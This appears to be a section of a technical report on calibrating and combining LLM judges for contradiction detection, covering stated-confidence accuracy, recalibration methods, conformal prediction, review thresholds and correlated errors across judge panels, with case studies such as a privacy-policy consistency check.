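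## How far stated confidence can be trusted, and how to correct it

Language models are usually overconfident on hard questions, but they are right more often when their stated confidence is higher. A stated 90% is therefore a poor estimate of accuracy, but it can still help someone choose which verdicts to recheck. Most of the evidence comes from tasks other than judging consistency. There appears to be no published test of whether current models' stated confidence matches their accuracy on contradiction verdicts.

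### Judges that choose the better answer

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. One answer in each pair is correct and the other contains a subtle error. The judges picked the better answer and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. These are the results for seven of them:

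| Judge | Accuracy | ECE (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 12 |
| o3-mini | 74% | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 27% | 57 |

Guessing would score 50%, so GPT-4.1 nano's result is strange. Either weak judges found the wrong answers more convincing, or the scoring counted some replies as errors for another reason, which would also inflate the calibration error.

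GPT-4.1 was far too confident, but its stated confidence was still useful. It stated confidence of about 90% or more for 133 verdicts, and 83% of those were right. Only about 51% of the other 217 were right, which is no better than guessing. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 stated that much confidence for about two-thirds of their verdicts, and about nine in ten of those were right.

### Overconfidence grows with difficulty

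*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where their accuracy averaged 59%, and underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

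These sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built another, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty varies. Given a person's sex and an age they have already reached, the model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables supply the true probability. For guesses within one year, the models stated 34% on average, and the true figure was 10%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 81%, and the true figure was 92%. The models' confidence rose as the task got easier, but by less than the true probability did. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard–easy effect.

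If consistency judges behave similarly, a judge that looks well calibrated on direct negations will be overconfident on subtler conflicts. The pairs used to measure calibration should therefore be about as hard as the ones the judge will check later.

On LifeEval, the correlation between stated and true probability averaged 0.94 for the five models that reason before answering and 0.48 for the other six. But the other six included small and old models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Haiku 3, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

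*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, running GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. Its Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard level and 0.121 at high effort, so raising effort from low to standard helped, but raising it to high didn't help further. Reasoning also doesn't guarantee a usable number, since o3-mini gave nearly every fact in the Wikipedia study a score close to 0 or 1.

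Their full test covered 15 models and 200 unpublished questions with four options each. Some questions were practically unanswerable, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four types of question.

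ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report that five of the models did worse than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%, which would score 0.1875. That comparison is misleading. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.21, which is worse than the guesser's. But even perfect calibration can't produce an expected score above 0.25, so Flash-Lite's 0.367 does show serious miscalibration.

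### Small models that nearly always state 95%

*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 524 trivia questions. On average, the models gave 95% or more confidence to 92% of their answers, although most of the models were right only 59% to 76% of the time. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 53% and 68%, where 50% is chance, and that small advantage came from the few answers given lower confidence.

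No formula can correct confidence numbers that are nearly all the same, because they don't show which answers are more doubtful. Cacioli recommends checking for this before measuring calibration, and rejecting a model's numbers if they take fewer than three different values or if more than 95% of them fall on the same side of 50%. The second rule would reject every sensible judge that chooses between two labels, because such a judge never states less than 50% confidence in the label it chose. For a consistency judge, it's better to check whether one or two values account for nearly all the verdicts.

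Stated confidence may be more reliable in larger models. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 71% for a larger Gemma model. The prompts also differed, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Tests on entailment and contradiction

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, come closest to testing a consistency judge. They asked five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to label pairs from MNLI, among other tasks, and then state their confidence. On MNLI and three other fairly easy tasks, stated confidence was typically about as well calibrated as token probabilities, or better, though this varied a lot by model and prompt. On a hard exam with ten options per question, the models were right 16% to 29% of the time, and their stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points.

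The MNLI result is only weak evidence about contradictions because it combines all three labels. The hypotheses also often contain wording that gives away the answer, so real documents are probably harder. With one prompt, Mistral 7B gave a readable confidence number for only 5% of its MNLI answers. Anyone who discards unreadable replies should report how many there were, because the remaining verdicts may not be typical.

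*Rethinking STS and NLI in Large Language Models* (2023) also found overconfidence on NLI, but it tested ChatGPT and LLaMA-2 models that are now obsolete, using medical pairs and ChaosNLI. *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on a related task, checking medical claims. The model's stated confidence didn't always match its accuracy, but its more confident verdicts were right more often.

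### Fitting a curve to labelled verdicts

The cheapest correction is to compare stated confidence with accuracy on labelled pairs and replace each number with the accuracy it has gone with. The judge in the earlier example was right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time when it stated 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60. When confidence takes many values, few verdicts share each one, so a smooth curve is more reliable. Platt scaling fits a curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

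ln(c / (1 − c)) = a + b × ln(s / (1 − s))

Here s is the stated confidence and c is the corrected one. With a = 0.25 and b = 0.39, the judge's three stated confidences become 0.80, 0.69 and 0.60. Temperature scaling sets a to 0 and fits only b. With b = 0.47, it gives 0.80, 0.66 and 0.55. This fits slightly worse, but estimating one number takes fewer labels than estimating two.

For a consistency judge, the procedure is:

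1. Label a few hundred pairs from the documents the judge will check, or from very similar ones.
2. Convert each stated confidence to the probability of a contradiction. This lets Platt scaling correct the two verdicts by different amounts, whereas temperature scaling treats them alike.
3. Change any 0 or 1 to a value such as 0.01 or 0.99, because the formula can't handle certainty.
4. Fit the curve on some of the pairs and calculate the Brier score on the rest.
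5. Fit it again whenever the model or the prompt changes.

The gains from recalibration vary by method. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026), temperature scaling reduced Llama 3.1 8B's ECE from 0.386 to 0.154 on questions about common misconceptions, while Platt scaling reduced it only to 0.363. The model's AUROC stayed at 79% with both methods.

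On trivia questions, Platt scaling made stated confidence better calibrated, reducing the ECE from 0.046 to 0.013, but useless for choosing what to recheck. After scaling, the AUROC was 50%, and the Brier score was 0.249, almost exactly what a model would get by always stating 50%. The original confidence had contained little information (its AUROC was only 53%), and the scaling curve seems to have flattened it.

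Curve fitting requires enough labelled pairs and assumes that future pairs will resemble them. If 21 of 30 verdicts with a stated confidence of 0.80 are right, the observed accuracy is 70%, but the true figure could easily be 16 points higher or lower.

Correcting confidence numbers is especially useful before combining them across models. Mantravadi and colleagues combined theirs without correcting them. If GPT-4o states 0.9 but is right 70% of the time at that level, while the NLI model gives 0.8 and is right 85% of the time, their formula gives the less reliable model's answer when the two disagree.

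### Using the probability of the opposite answer

Another correction needs no labels. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, suggest that a model tends to accept a claim it knows little about just because the claim is in the prompt. It might give 60% to the claim that an actor was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Their method has the model rate several incompatible claims separately and, if the total exceeds 100%, divides each probability by the total. In this example, each 60% becomes 60 / 120 = 50%.

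The full method also averages this figure with the share of repeated answers that agree. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was lower than the best alternative's by 0.077 and 0.092 on two sets of factual questions, and by 0.055 on claims in biographies.

A model can rate both the claim that two statements conflict and the claim that they can both be true. These probabilities should add up to 1, so if the model gives 0.9 and 0.6, the corrected probability of a conflict is 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6. This assumes that the model overrates both claims by the same factor. Nobody seems to have tested this correction on contradictions, and Paleka and colleagues found that making forecasts consistent didn't make them more accurate. It's therefore worth checking the correction on labelled pairs of statements.

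### Probes on internal states

A model's internal states can contain more information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. The table compares the ECE of stated confidence with that of the probes Radharapu and colleagues trained, for two of their judges. The first test set resembles the probes' training data, which included nothing from the other two test sets.

| Judge and method | Similar to training data | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
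|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, stated confidence | 0.131 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| Llama 70B, probe | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B, stated confidence | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.027 |
| Qwen 32B, probe | 0.028 | 0.059 | 0.106 |

The probes transferred well to JudgeBench but made calibration worse on RewardBench, which is easier. They had learned from hard comparisons to give low estimates, which were too low where the judges were usually right. Using a probe on new material therefore assumes that the link between internal states and accuracy stays the same, so the probe should be tested on labelled pairs from that material.

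The benefit of a probe also depends on how good the model's stated confidence already is. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), a probe improved the Brier score on trivia questions from 0.246 to 0.116 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.120 to 0.103 for gpt-oss-20b. On school mathematics problems, the probe for gpt-oss-20b did slightly worse than the model's stated confidence.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and uses the internal estimate to adjust the model's stated confidence, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. It also found that when a model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same response, the internal patterns for accuracy and stated confidence pointed in nearly opposite directions. That is a reason to ask for confidence in a second request. But Meyer and colleagues found that DeepSeek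 Flash's stated confidence was closer to its accuracy when requested together with the answer, so someone setting up a judge should try both methods.

### Training a model to state its confidence accurately

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, trained models with a version of the Brier score. The model answers a question, and the method reads how likely the model is to state each confidence from 0 to 100. The penalty is:

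penalty = Σ qᵢ × (y − i / 100)²

Here qᵢ is the chance that the model states i, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of stating 90 and a 40% chance of stating 50. If the answer is wrong, the penalty is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.586. If it is right, the penalty is 0.106. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty, which is lowest when the model states the number closest to its real chance of being right.

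The training used questions that require several steps of reasoning. Across those and four other sets of questions, the average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5 7B. The improvement did not fully transfer to other kinds of questions. Llama's ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041 on the kind used in training, but only from 0.147 to 0.139 on one of the other sets.

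Training a model to state its confidence requires examples where that confidence should be low as well as high. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) had Gemma 3 4B answer each trivia question ten times and trained it to state roughly the share of those answers that were right. The first attempt left out questions whose most common answer was wrong, so nearly all the remaining examples had high target confidence. The model's AUROC fell from 55% to 51%.

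Including the difficult questions in training raised the AUROC to 77%, but nearly all the model's stated confidences were then either 5% or 95%. It was right 22% of the time at 5% and 77% of the time at 95%, so a simple curve could correct both numbers. More seriously, its accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 57% to 50%, so anyone who trains a judge this way should recheck its verdicts as well as its confidence.

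According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, can learn only from confidence numbers that the model already produces. If the model nearly always states 95%, there are few other numbers to reward. The paper's solution is to train the model on examples with a better range of confidence numbers before reinforcement learning.

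Even successful training can leave large gaps between stated confidence and accuracy. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training raised the share of right answers at a confidence of 0.7 or more from 24% to 78%. But the trained model was right only 38% of the time when it stated a confidence between 0.5 and 0.7.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible verdicts instead of correcting the stated confidence. If the target is 90%, at least 90% of the sets will include the right verdict on average. This guarantee doesn't require the judge to be accurate or calibrated, although a poor judge will produce larger sets. It assumes that the new pairs come from the same mix as the labelled ones.

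For a consistency judge with 199 labelled pairs and a target of 90%:

1. For each pair, calculate 1 minus the probability that the judge gave to the right label. This is large when the judge was confidently wrong.
2. Sort the 199 results and take the 180th smallest, because 0.9 × (199 + 1) = 180. Suppose it is 0.70.
3. For a new pair, include every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

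If the judge gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.95, the set of labels contains only "contradiction". If the judge gives it 0.60, "no contradiction" has 0.40, so the set contains both labels and a person should look at the pair.

The guarantee applies to all the sets together, not to the single-label sets alone. A set with both labels always includes the right one, so all the errors fall among the single-label sets. If 40 of 100 sets contain both labels and 10 sets are wrong, the error rate is 10% overall but 17% among the 60 single-label sets.

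If only 3% of pairs are contradictory, a judge could meet the 90% target while missing every contradiction. The solution is to set a separate cut-off for each label, one using only contradictory pairs and the other using only compatible pairs. Each type of pair then has its own 90% guarantee. This requires at least nine labelled contradictions. If 3% of pairs are contradictory, someone would have to label about 300 random pairs to find that many, and many more for a stable cut-off.

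The wide ranges that Gupta and Kumar found around judges' 1-to-5 consistency grades were conformal sets. Gupta and Kumar recommend accepting a grade when its set contains one or two values and considering human annotation when it contains all five. Under that rule, nearly all consistency grades would go to human annotators.

They also treat the size of a set as a sign of how hard the individual summary is to judge, but their method doesn't really support this. It adds the same margin on both sides of every grade that a judge gives for a particular quality, so two summaries with the same grade always get sets of the same size, even if the summaries are very different. A consistency judge's sets are more informative if they use the judge's probability for each pair, as in the steps above.

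### When contradictions are rarer than in the labelled pairs

Like precision, calibration changes with the base rate. Suppose a test set has 500 contradictory pairs and 500 compatible ones. The judge gives a 0.9 probability of conflict to 90 of the contradictory pairs and 10 of the compatible ones. It is perfectly calibrated at that level, since 90 of those 100 pairs conflict.

The judge therefore gives 18% of contradictory pairs and 2% of compatible pairs a score of 0.9. In a set of 1,000 pairs, 30 of which are contradictory, that score goes to 0.18 × 30 = 5.4 contradictory pairs and 0.02 × 970 = 19.4 compatible pairs. Only 5.4 / 24.8 = 22% of the pairs scored 0.9 in this set are contradictory.

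The same correction works for any probability. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 0.9 has odds of 9. The formula is:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate)

Here the new odds are 9 × (0.03 / 0.97) / (0.5 / 0.5) = 0.278, and the new probability is 0.278 / 1.278 = 0.22. Other values change as follows:

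| Calibrated where 50% of pairs conflict | Corrected for 3% |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.70 | 0.07 |
| 0.90 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 0.37 |
| 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 0.999 | 0.97 |

When contradictions are rare, the most useful distinctions are near the top of the confidence scale, where models' stated confidence is least precise. The 0 to 20 scale suggested earlier has no value between 0.95 and 1, so it can't express most of this range. Token probabilities or a probe may do better, if they are available for the judge model.

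The base-rate correction needs calibrated probabilities, so the calibration curve has to be applied first. The correction also assumes that the judge's scores for contradictory pairs and for compatible pairs are each distributed as they were in the test set. Like the assumption of a fixed false-positive rate, this often fails on other data. If the judge gives 0.9 to only 0.5% of the compatible pairs in the real collection, the 19.4 false alarms fall to about 4.9, and 53% of the pairs with that score conflict. The 22% figure may therefore be too low, and labelling some high-scoring pairs from the real collection will show whether it is.

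### Setting a threshold for human review

With a calibrated probability of conflict, p, the threshold depends on what errors cost. Suppose a review takes 2 minutes, a missed contradiction eventually costs 100 minutes and a false report costs 50. If the reviewer is always right, a review is worthwhile when it costs less than both alternatives:

- Leaving the pair unflagged has an expected cost of 100 × p minutes, which is more than 2 if p is above 0.02.
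- Reporting a contradiction without review has an expected cost of 50 × (1 − p) minutes, which is more than 2 if p is below 0.96.

People should therefore review pairs between 0.02 and 0.96. Here is how that might work for 1,000 pairs with about 30 contradictions:

| Corrected probability | Pairs | Expected contradictions | Pairs read for each contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 12 | 9 | 1.3 |
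| 0.22 | 50 | 11 | 4.5 |
| 0.03 | 200 | 6 | 33 |
| 0.005 | 738 | 4 | 200 |

The first three groups require 262 reviews, which should find 26 of the 30 contradictions. Reading the last group to find the other four would take almost 25 hours. If people have time for only 62 reviews, they should read the first two groups, which contain about 20 contradictions.

When the costs are unclear, users can instead choose a confidence cut-off by counting errors on labelled pairs. Research on selective prediction studies the trade-off between accepting more answers and making fewer mistakes among them. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) applies this research to fact-checking. In Tian and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1, accepting verdicts at about 90% confidence or more leaves 217 of the 350 for review and lets 22 errors through. Lowering the cut-off to about 85%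 leaves only 90 for review but lets 80 errors through. Because models state so few distinct confidence values, a small change in the cut-off can switch a large share of the verdicts between acceptance and review.

The cut-off needs to be tested on labelled pairs that weren't used to choose it. If 100 accepted verdicts contain no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%. It takes about 300 error-free verdicts to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Reviewers should also keep reading a random sample of the verdicts above the cut-off, because errors the judge makes with high confidence won't otherwise reach them.

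## Repeating the question and using several judges

Someone who doubts a verdict can ask the judge the same question again, or ask other models. Repeating the question reduces random errors. Other models can also correct errors that the first one makes every time, but only if they don't make the same errors.

### Asking the same judge again

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models choose the better of two answers to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a task differed from its most common verdict on that task. The rate averaged 24% on 15 of the tasks and 3% on the other 14. Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers from run to run, so some of the variation may reflect position bias instead of chance.

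Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four newer judges ten times each at temperature 0, also on comparisons of answers. The rates ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to almost 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was about 5% overall, but about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict changed at least once.

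A judge can give the same verdict repeatedly and still be wrong. Suppose a judge gives the right verdict on one pair of statements in 70% of runs, and on another pair in 30%. A majority vote over 11 runs will be right 92% of the time on the first pair and 8% on the second. The vote makes both verdicts more predictable, but the average accuracy across the two pairs is still 50%.

Yagubyan found that a single verdict matched the majority of 50 runs about 87% of the time, and that it took 11 runs to match it 95% of the time. Rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, and the two models' majority verdicts differed on 7 of the 29 tasks. Repeating one prompt with one model wouldn't reveal either problem.

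Repetition did help in the ContraDoc test, where a majority vote reduced GPT-4o's false alarms. In a search like VeriSpec's, repeated passes also give the judge more chances to find a conflict. Extra runs matter less for totals, because verdicts that change in opposite directions between runs tend to cancel out. When Ayyagari used Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts to rank ten models, the top few were the same in all ten runs.

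One way to limit the number of runs is to judge every pair of statements three times and add runs only where the verdicts differ. Repeating the question won't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time, which is the main reason to add other judges.

### The arithmetic of majority voting

Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, so that one judge's mistake on a pair makes the others no more likely to be wrong. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

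0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. Nine such judges would reach 98%. If the judges always make the same mistakes, accuracy stays at 80%, however many judges there are. Voting lowers accuracy when independent judges are each right less than half the time. For example, the majority vote of three judges that are each right 40% of the time is right only 35% of the time.

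Unanimity is strong evidence only if the judges' errors are independent. If three judges are each right on 80% of pairs and err independently, all three are right on 51.2% of pairs and all three are wrong on 0.8%, so a unanimous verdict is right 98.5% of the time. If the judges share all their errors, every verdict is unanimous and 20% of them are wrong. A panel that agrees more often may therefore be less reliable.

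The number of votes needed to report a contradiction also matters. Suppose 1,000 pairs include 30 contradictions, and each judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. With independent errors, the expected results are:

| Rule | Contradictions caught (of 30) | False alarms (of 970) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 24 | 97 | 20% |
| At least one of three | 30 | 263 | 10% |
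| At least two of three | 27 | 27 | 50% |
| All three | 15 | 1 | 94% |

If the judges shared all their errors, every row would be the same as the first. Real panels fall somewhere in between.

### How far models share their errors

Researchers usually measure shared errors by correlation, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if two judges are always wrong on the same items. The average correlation, ρ, gives an "effective" number of votes for a panel of n judges:

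effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports the test closest to consistency judging. Nine models from seven families gave each of 1,000 ChaosNLI pairs one of the three NLI labels, and Kohli compared their answers with the most common human label. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges amounted to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent votes.

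The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 67.5% for the average judge and 71.8% for the best one, Qwen3-32B. Kohli estimated that nine judges with the same error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9%. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

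All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. On about half of these, the models typically answered "contradiction" where most people had chosen another label. Kohli's prompt named the three labels without defining them, so the models may share a looser reading of "contradiction" than the people had. Some of the panel's wrong answers are also defensible, since an average of 35% of people had chosen the same answer on the 51 pairs. But ambiguity can't explain all the shared errors, because the nine judges still amounted to only 2.7 independent votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

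Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem, since the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found across more than 350 models that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. With only two labels, two wrong judges always give the same answer, so the useful measure for a consistency panel is how often its judges are wrong on the same pairs.

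Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested much stronger models on 400 pairs of answers, where each judge had to pick the better one:

| Panel | Effective votes | Average judge's accuracy | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| Those three, three Gemini models and the five small models | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

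Adding the small models made the panel's errors more independent, but the three strong models were still slightly more accurate without them. On a second set of 300 comparisons, the mixed panel did better. It was right 71.3% of the time, while the majority vote of the three strong models was right 68.0% of the time, below their individual average of 71%. The effective number of votes is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't predict which panel will be most accurate.

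Results on other tasks are also mixed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data, a panel of 21 judge configurations was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it still beat every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Decision models may not provide an independent vote either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

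*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. But a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction, so this figure probably overstates how correlated judges' errors are on other tasks.

The best single judge often matches or beats a panel, but finding it requires labelled pairs. In Kohli's tests, the best judge was Qwen3-32B on one dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the photo-caption pairs, where Claude scored 84.2% and the panel 77.7%. Without labels, a panel is still a reasonable way to avoid relying on a poor judge.

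### Three judges on 293 pairs from privacy policies

Brackin's study shows how much a panel's results can depend on its members and its voting rule. Brackin used three models to split 123 privacy policies, collected in January 2026, into 6,061 statements. Software then paired promises with descriptions of what the same company does, and filters reduced 95,585 pairs to 293. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash judged each remaining pair, and Brackin counted a contradiction as confirmed if at least two of the three voted for it.

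All three judges gave the same verdict on 84% of the pairs, but a version of kappa for three or more raters was only 0.48, partly because the judges reported few contradictions. Gemini flagged 6.5% of the pairs as contradictions, Claude 13.0% and GPT-5 mini 16.4%.

These rates and the number of split votes are enough to work out how many pairs each voting rule would have confirmed:

| Votes required | Pairs confirmed |
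|---|---|
| At least one | 60 |
| At least two | 33 |
| All three | 12 |

Brackin later removed one of the 33 because its "promise" described something users could do, which left 32 confirmed pairs at 15 companies. The 12 unanimous pairs came from 8 companies. A unanimity rule can't confirm more pairs than the strictest judge flags, which here was Gemini's 19. Almost half of the original 33 were confirmed even though Gemini had not flagged them.

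Even the pairs that the judges unanimously called contradictory aren't all strict contradictions. In one pair, Notion promises not to disclose user information to advertise other companies' products through its services, but also says it discloses online identifiers to third parties through online advertising services. Both statements can be true if Notion uses those advertising services to promote its own product. The judges were applying Brackin's pragmatic standard, so calling this pair contradictory isn't necessarily an error.

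The panel may also have missed many contradictions. In a pilot that compared longer passages, a reviewer read 71 pairs that the NLI model had flagged and called 45 genuine, 19 borderline and 7 false alarms. The panel, made up of the same three models, dismissed 57 of the 71, which must include at least 31 of the 45 that the reviewer called genuine. For nine companies, it rejected every pair that the reviewer called genuine, including all nine for Tesla.

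Brackin describes three recurring reasons for the dismissals: the judges read promises too literally, excused practices as consistent with broad claims, or distinguished between personally identifiable and other information when the promise didn't. If all three judges read promises too literally, a majority vote can't correct them. But the pilot relied on one reviewer, and some of the disagreement may be about how loose the standard should be. Nobody has repeated this check on the final system, which compares shorter statements.

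In August 2026, Brackin ran the system again with DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3 as judges, all from different Chinese companies. Two of the three models that extracted the statements were also new. With the same similarity cut-off for choosing pairs, the new panel confirmed contradictions at 16 of the 123 companies, compared with 15 in the first run, and kappa rose to 0.57.

The totals were similar, but the two runs found contradictions in largely different sets of companies. Including pairs below the cut-off brought the new run's total to 25 companies, but only 9 of the original 15 were among them. Notion was one of the six missing. The extracted statements had also changed, so the judges may not have caused the difference. Four of the six were missing partly because a filter excluded some of the original pairs.

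No privacy expert has checked the verdicts in either run, so the panel's precision is unknown. Brackin, the sole author, founded a company that develops tools for analysing privacy policies. He read all 111 confirmed pairs from this collection and an older one and found none clearly wrong, but he could see the judges' verdicts and reasons. The first three judges also came from companies whose own policies were in the collection, and there were too few pairs to test for self-preference. The confirmed pairs are best treated as candidates for an expert to read.

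### When judges read the same rules differently

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicts in OpenAI's Model Spec by comparing how models behave. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other, such as a request to tell a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs. If five OpenAI models that are supposed to follow the same rules respond very differently, the rules may be unclear or in conflict.

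Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether the responses complied with the Model Spec. Where the OpenAI models' responses differed most, a majority of the judges found a problem with all five responses in 9.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.7% where they differed least. This suggests comparing behaviour is a good way to find passages worth reading, but it doesn't prove the rules conflict, because a sixth response might have satisfied all the rules.

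The judges often disagreed. Of 5,000 responses, Claude flagged 48.1%, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses, and kappa across all three was 0.42. The voting rule again made a large difference. If one judge's objection had been enough, the 9.7% would have been 49.4%.

Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the rules. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 judged the response acceptable because nothing in it was false. Claude judged that it violated the rules on factual accuracy because it left out well-established science. A third vote would produce a verdict, but whoever maintains the rules would still have to decide whether omissions count as violations.

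Judges can also disagree about facts. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2026 study by the fact-checking platform Lenz with authors at Bocconi University and the American College of Sofia, had five models rate claims that users had submitted to the platform. The models were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sonar Deep Research and Grok 4.5. They could search the web and chose from five labels between "True" and "False". They disagreed on the label for 63% of 997 claims, and on 11% no label got a majority.

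In almost two-thirds of the disagreements behind the 63% figure, the labels were at most one step apart, such as "True" and "Mostly True", so the figure makes the disagreement sound worse than it was. The labels were two or more steps apart on 23% of all claims. A consistency judge with two labels has no intermediate answers, so the 63% figure doesn't measure how often these models would disagree about contradictions. The models' stated confidence was also a poor warning of disagreement, because they rated their confidence 9 or 10 out of 10 for 76% of their answers.

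Lenz had no gold labels, so the study can't show which model was most accurate. But on 34 claims, one model answered "True" and another "False", so at least one of them was wrong.

### What disagreement proves without labels

Andrés Corrada-Emmanuel studies how to evaluate judges without an answer key. This work builds on the fact that when judges disagree, at least one must be wrong, but when they agree, they may all be right or all be wrong.

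Suppose two judges label 100 pairs of statements as contradictory or compatible and disagree on 30. Exactly one judge is wrong on each of those 30 pairs, so their average accuracy can't be higher than 85%. If a task requires both judges to be at least 90% accurate on these pairs, at least one of them falls short. Their average accuracy could be as low as 15%, because they could both be wrong on all 70 pairs where they agree.

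By the same reasoning, the judges in Brackin's first panel had an average accuracy of at most 94.5%. They split on 48 of 293 pairs, so at least 48 of their 879 individual verdicts were wrong. We can't tell from the votes how far below this limit their accuracy was. The limit assumes that every pair has one right answer under the standard in the prompt.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses this kind of reasoning to detect judges that fall below a minimum accuracy. Because nobody knows how many items have each label, the method considers the possible numbers. For example, suppose judge A flags 90 of 100 pairs and judge B flags 10, and each must be right on at least half of the contradictory pairs and half of the compatible ones:

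- A left only 10 pairs unflagged, so it can meet the requirement only if there are at most 20 compatible pairs.
- B flagged only 10 pairs, so it can meet the requirement only if there are at most 20 contradictory pairs.

The 100 pairs can't satisfy both conditions, so at least one judge fails. The votes don't show which one.

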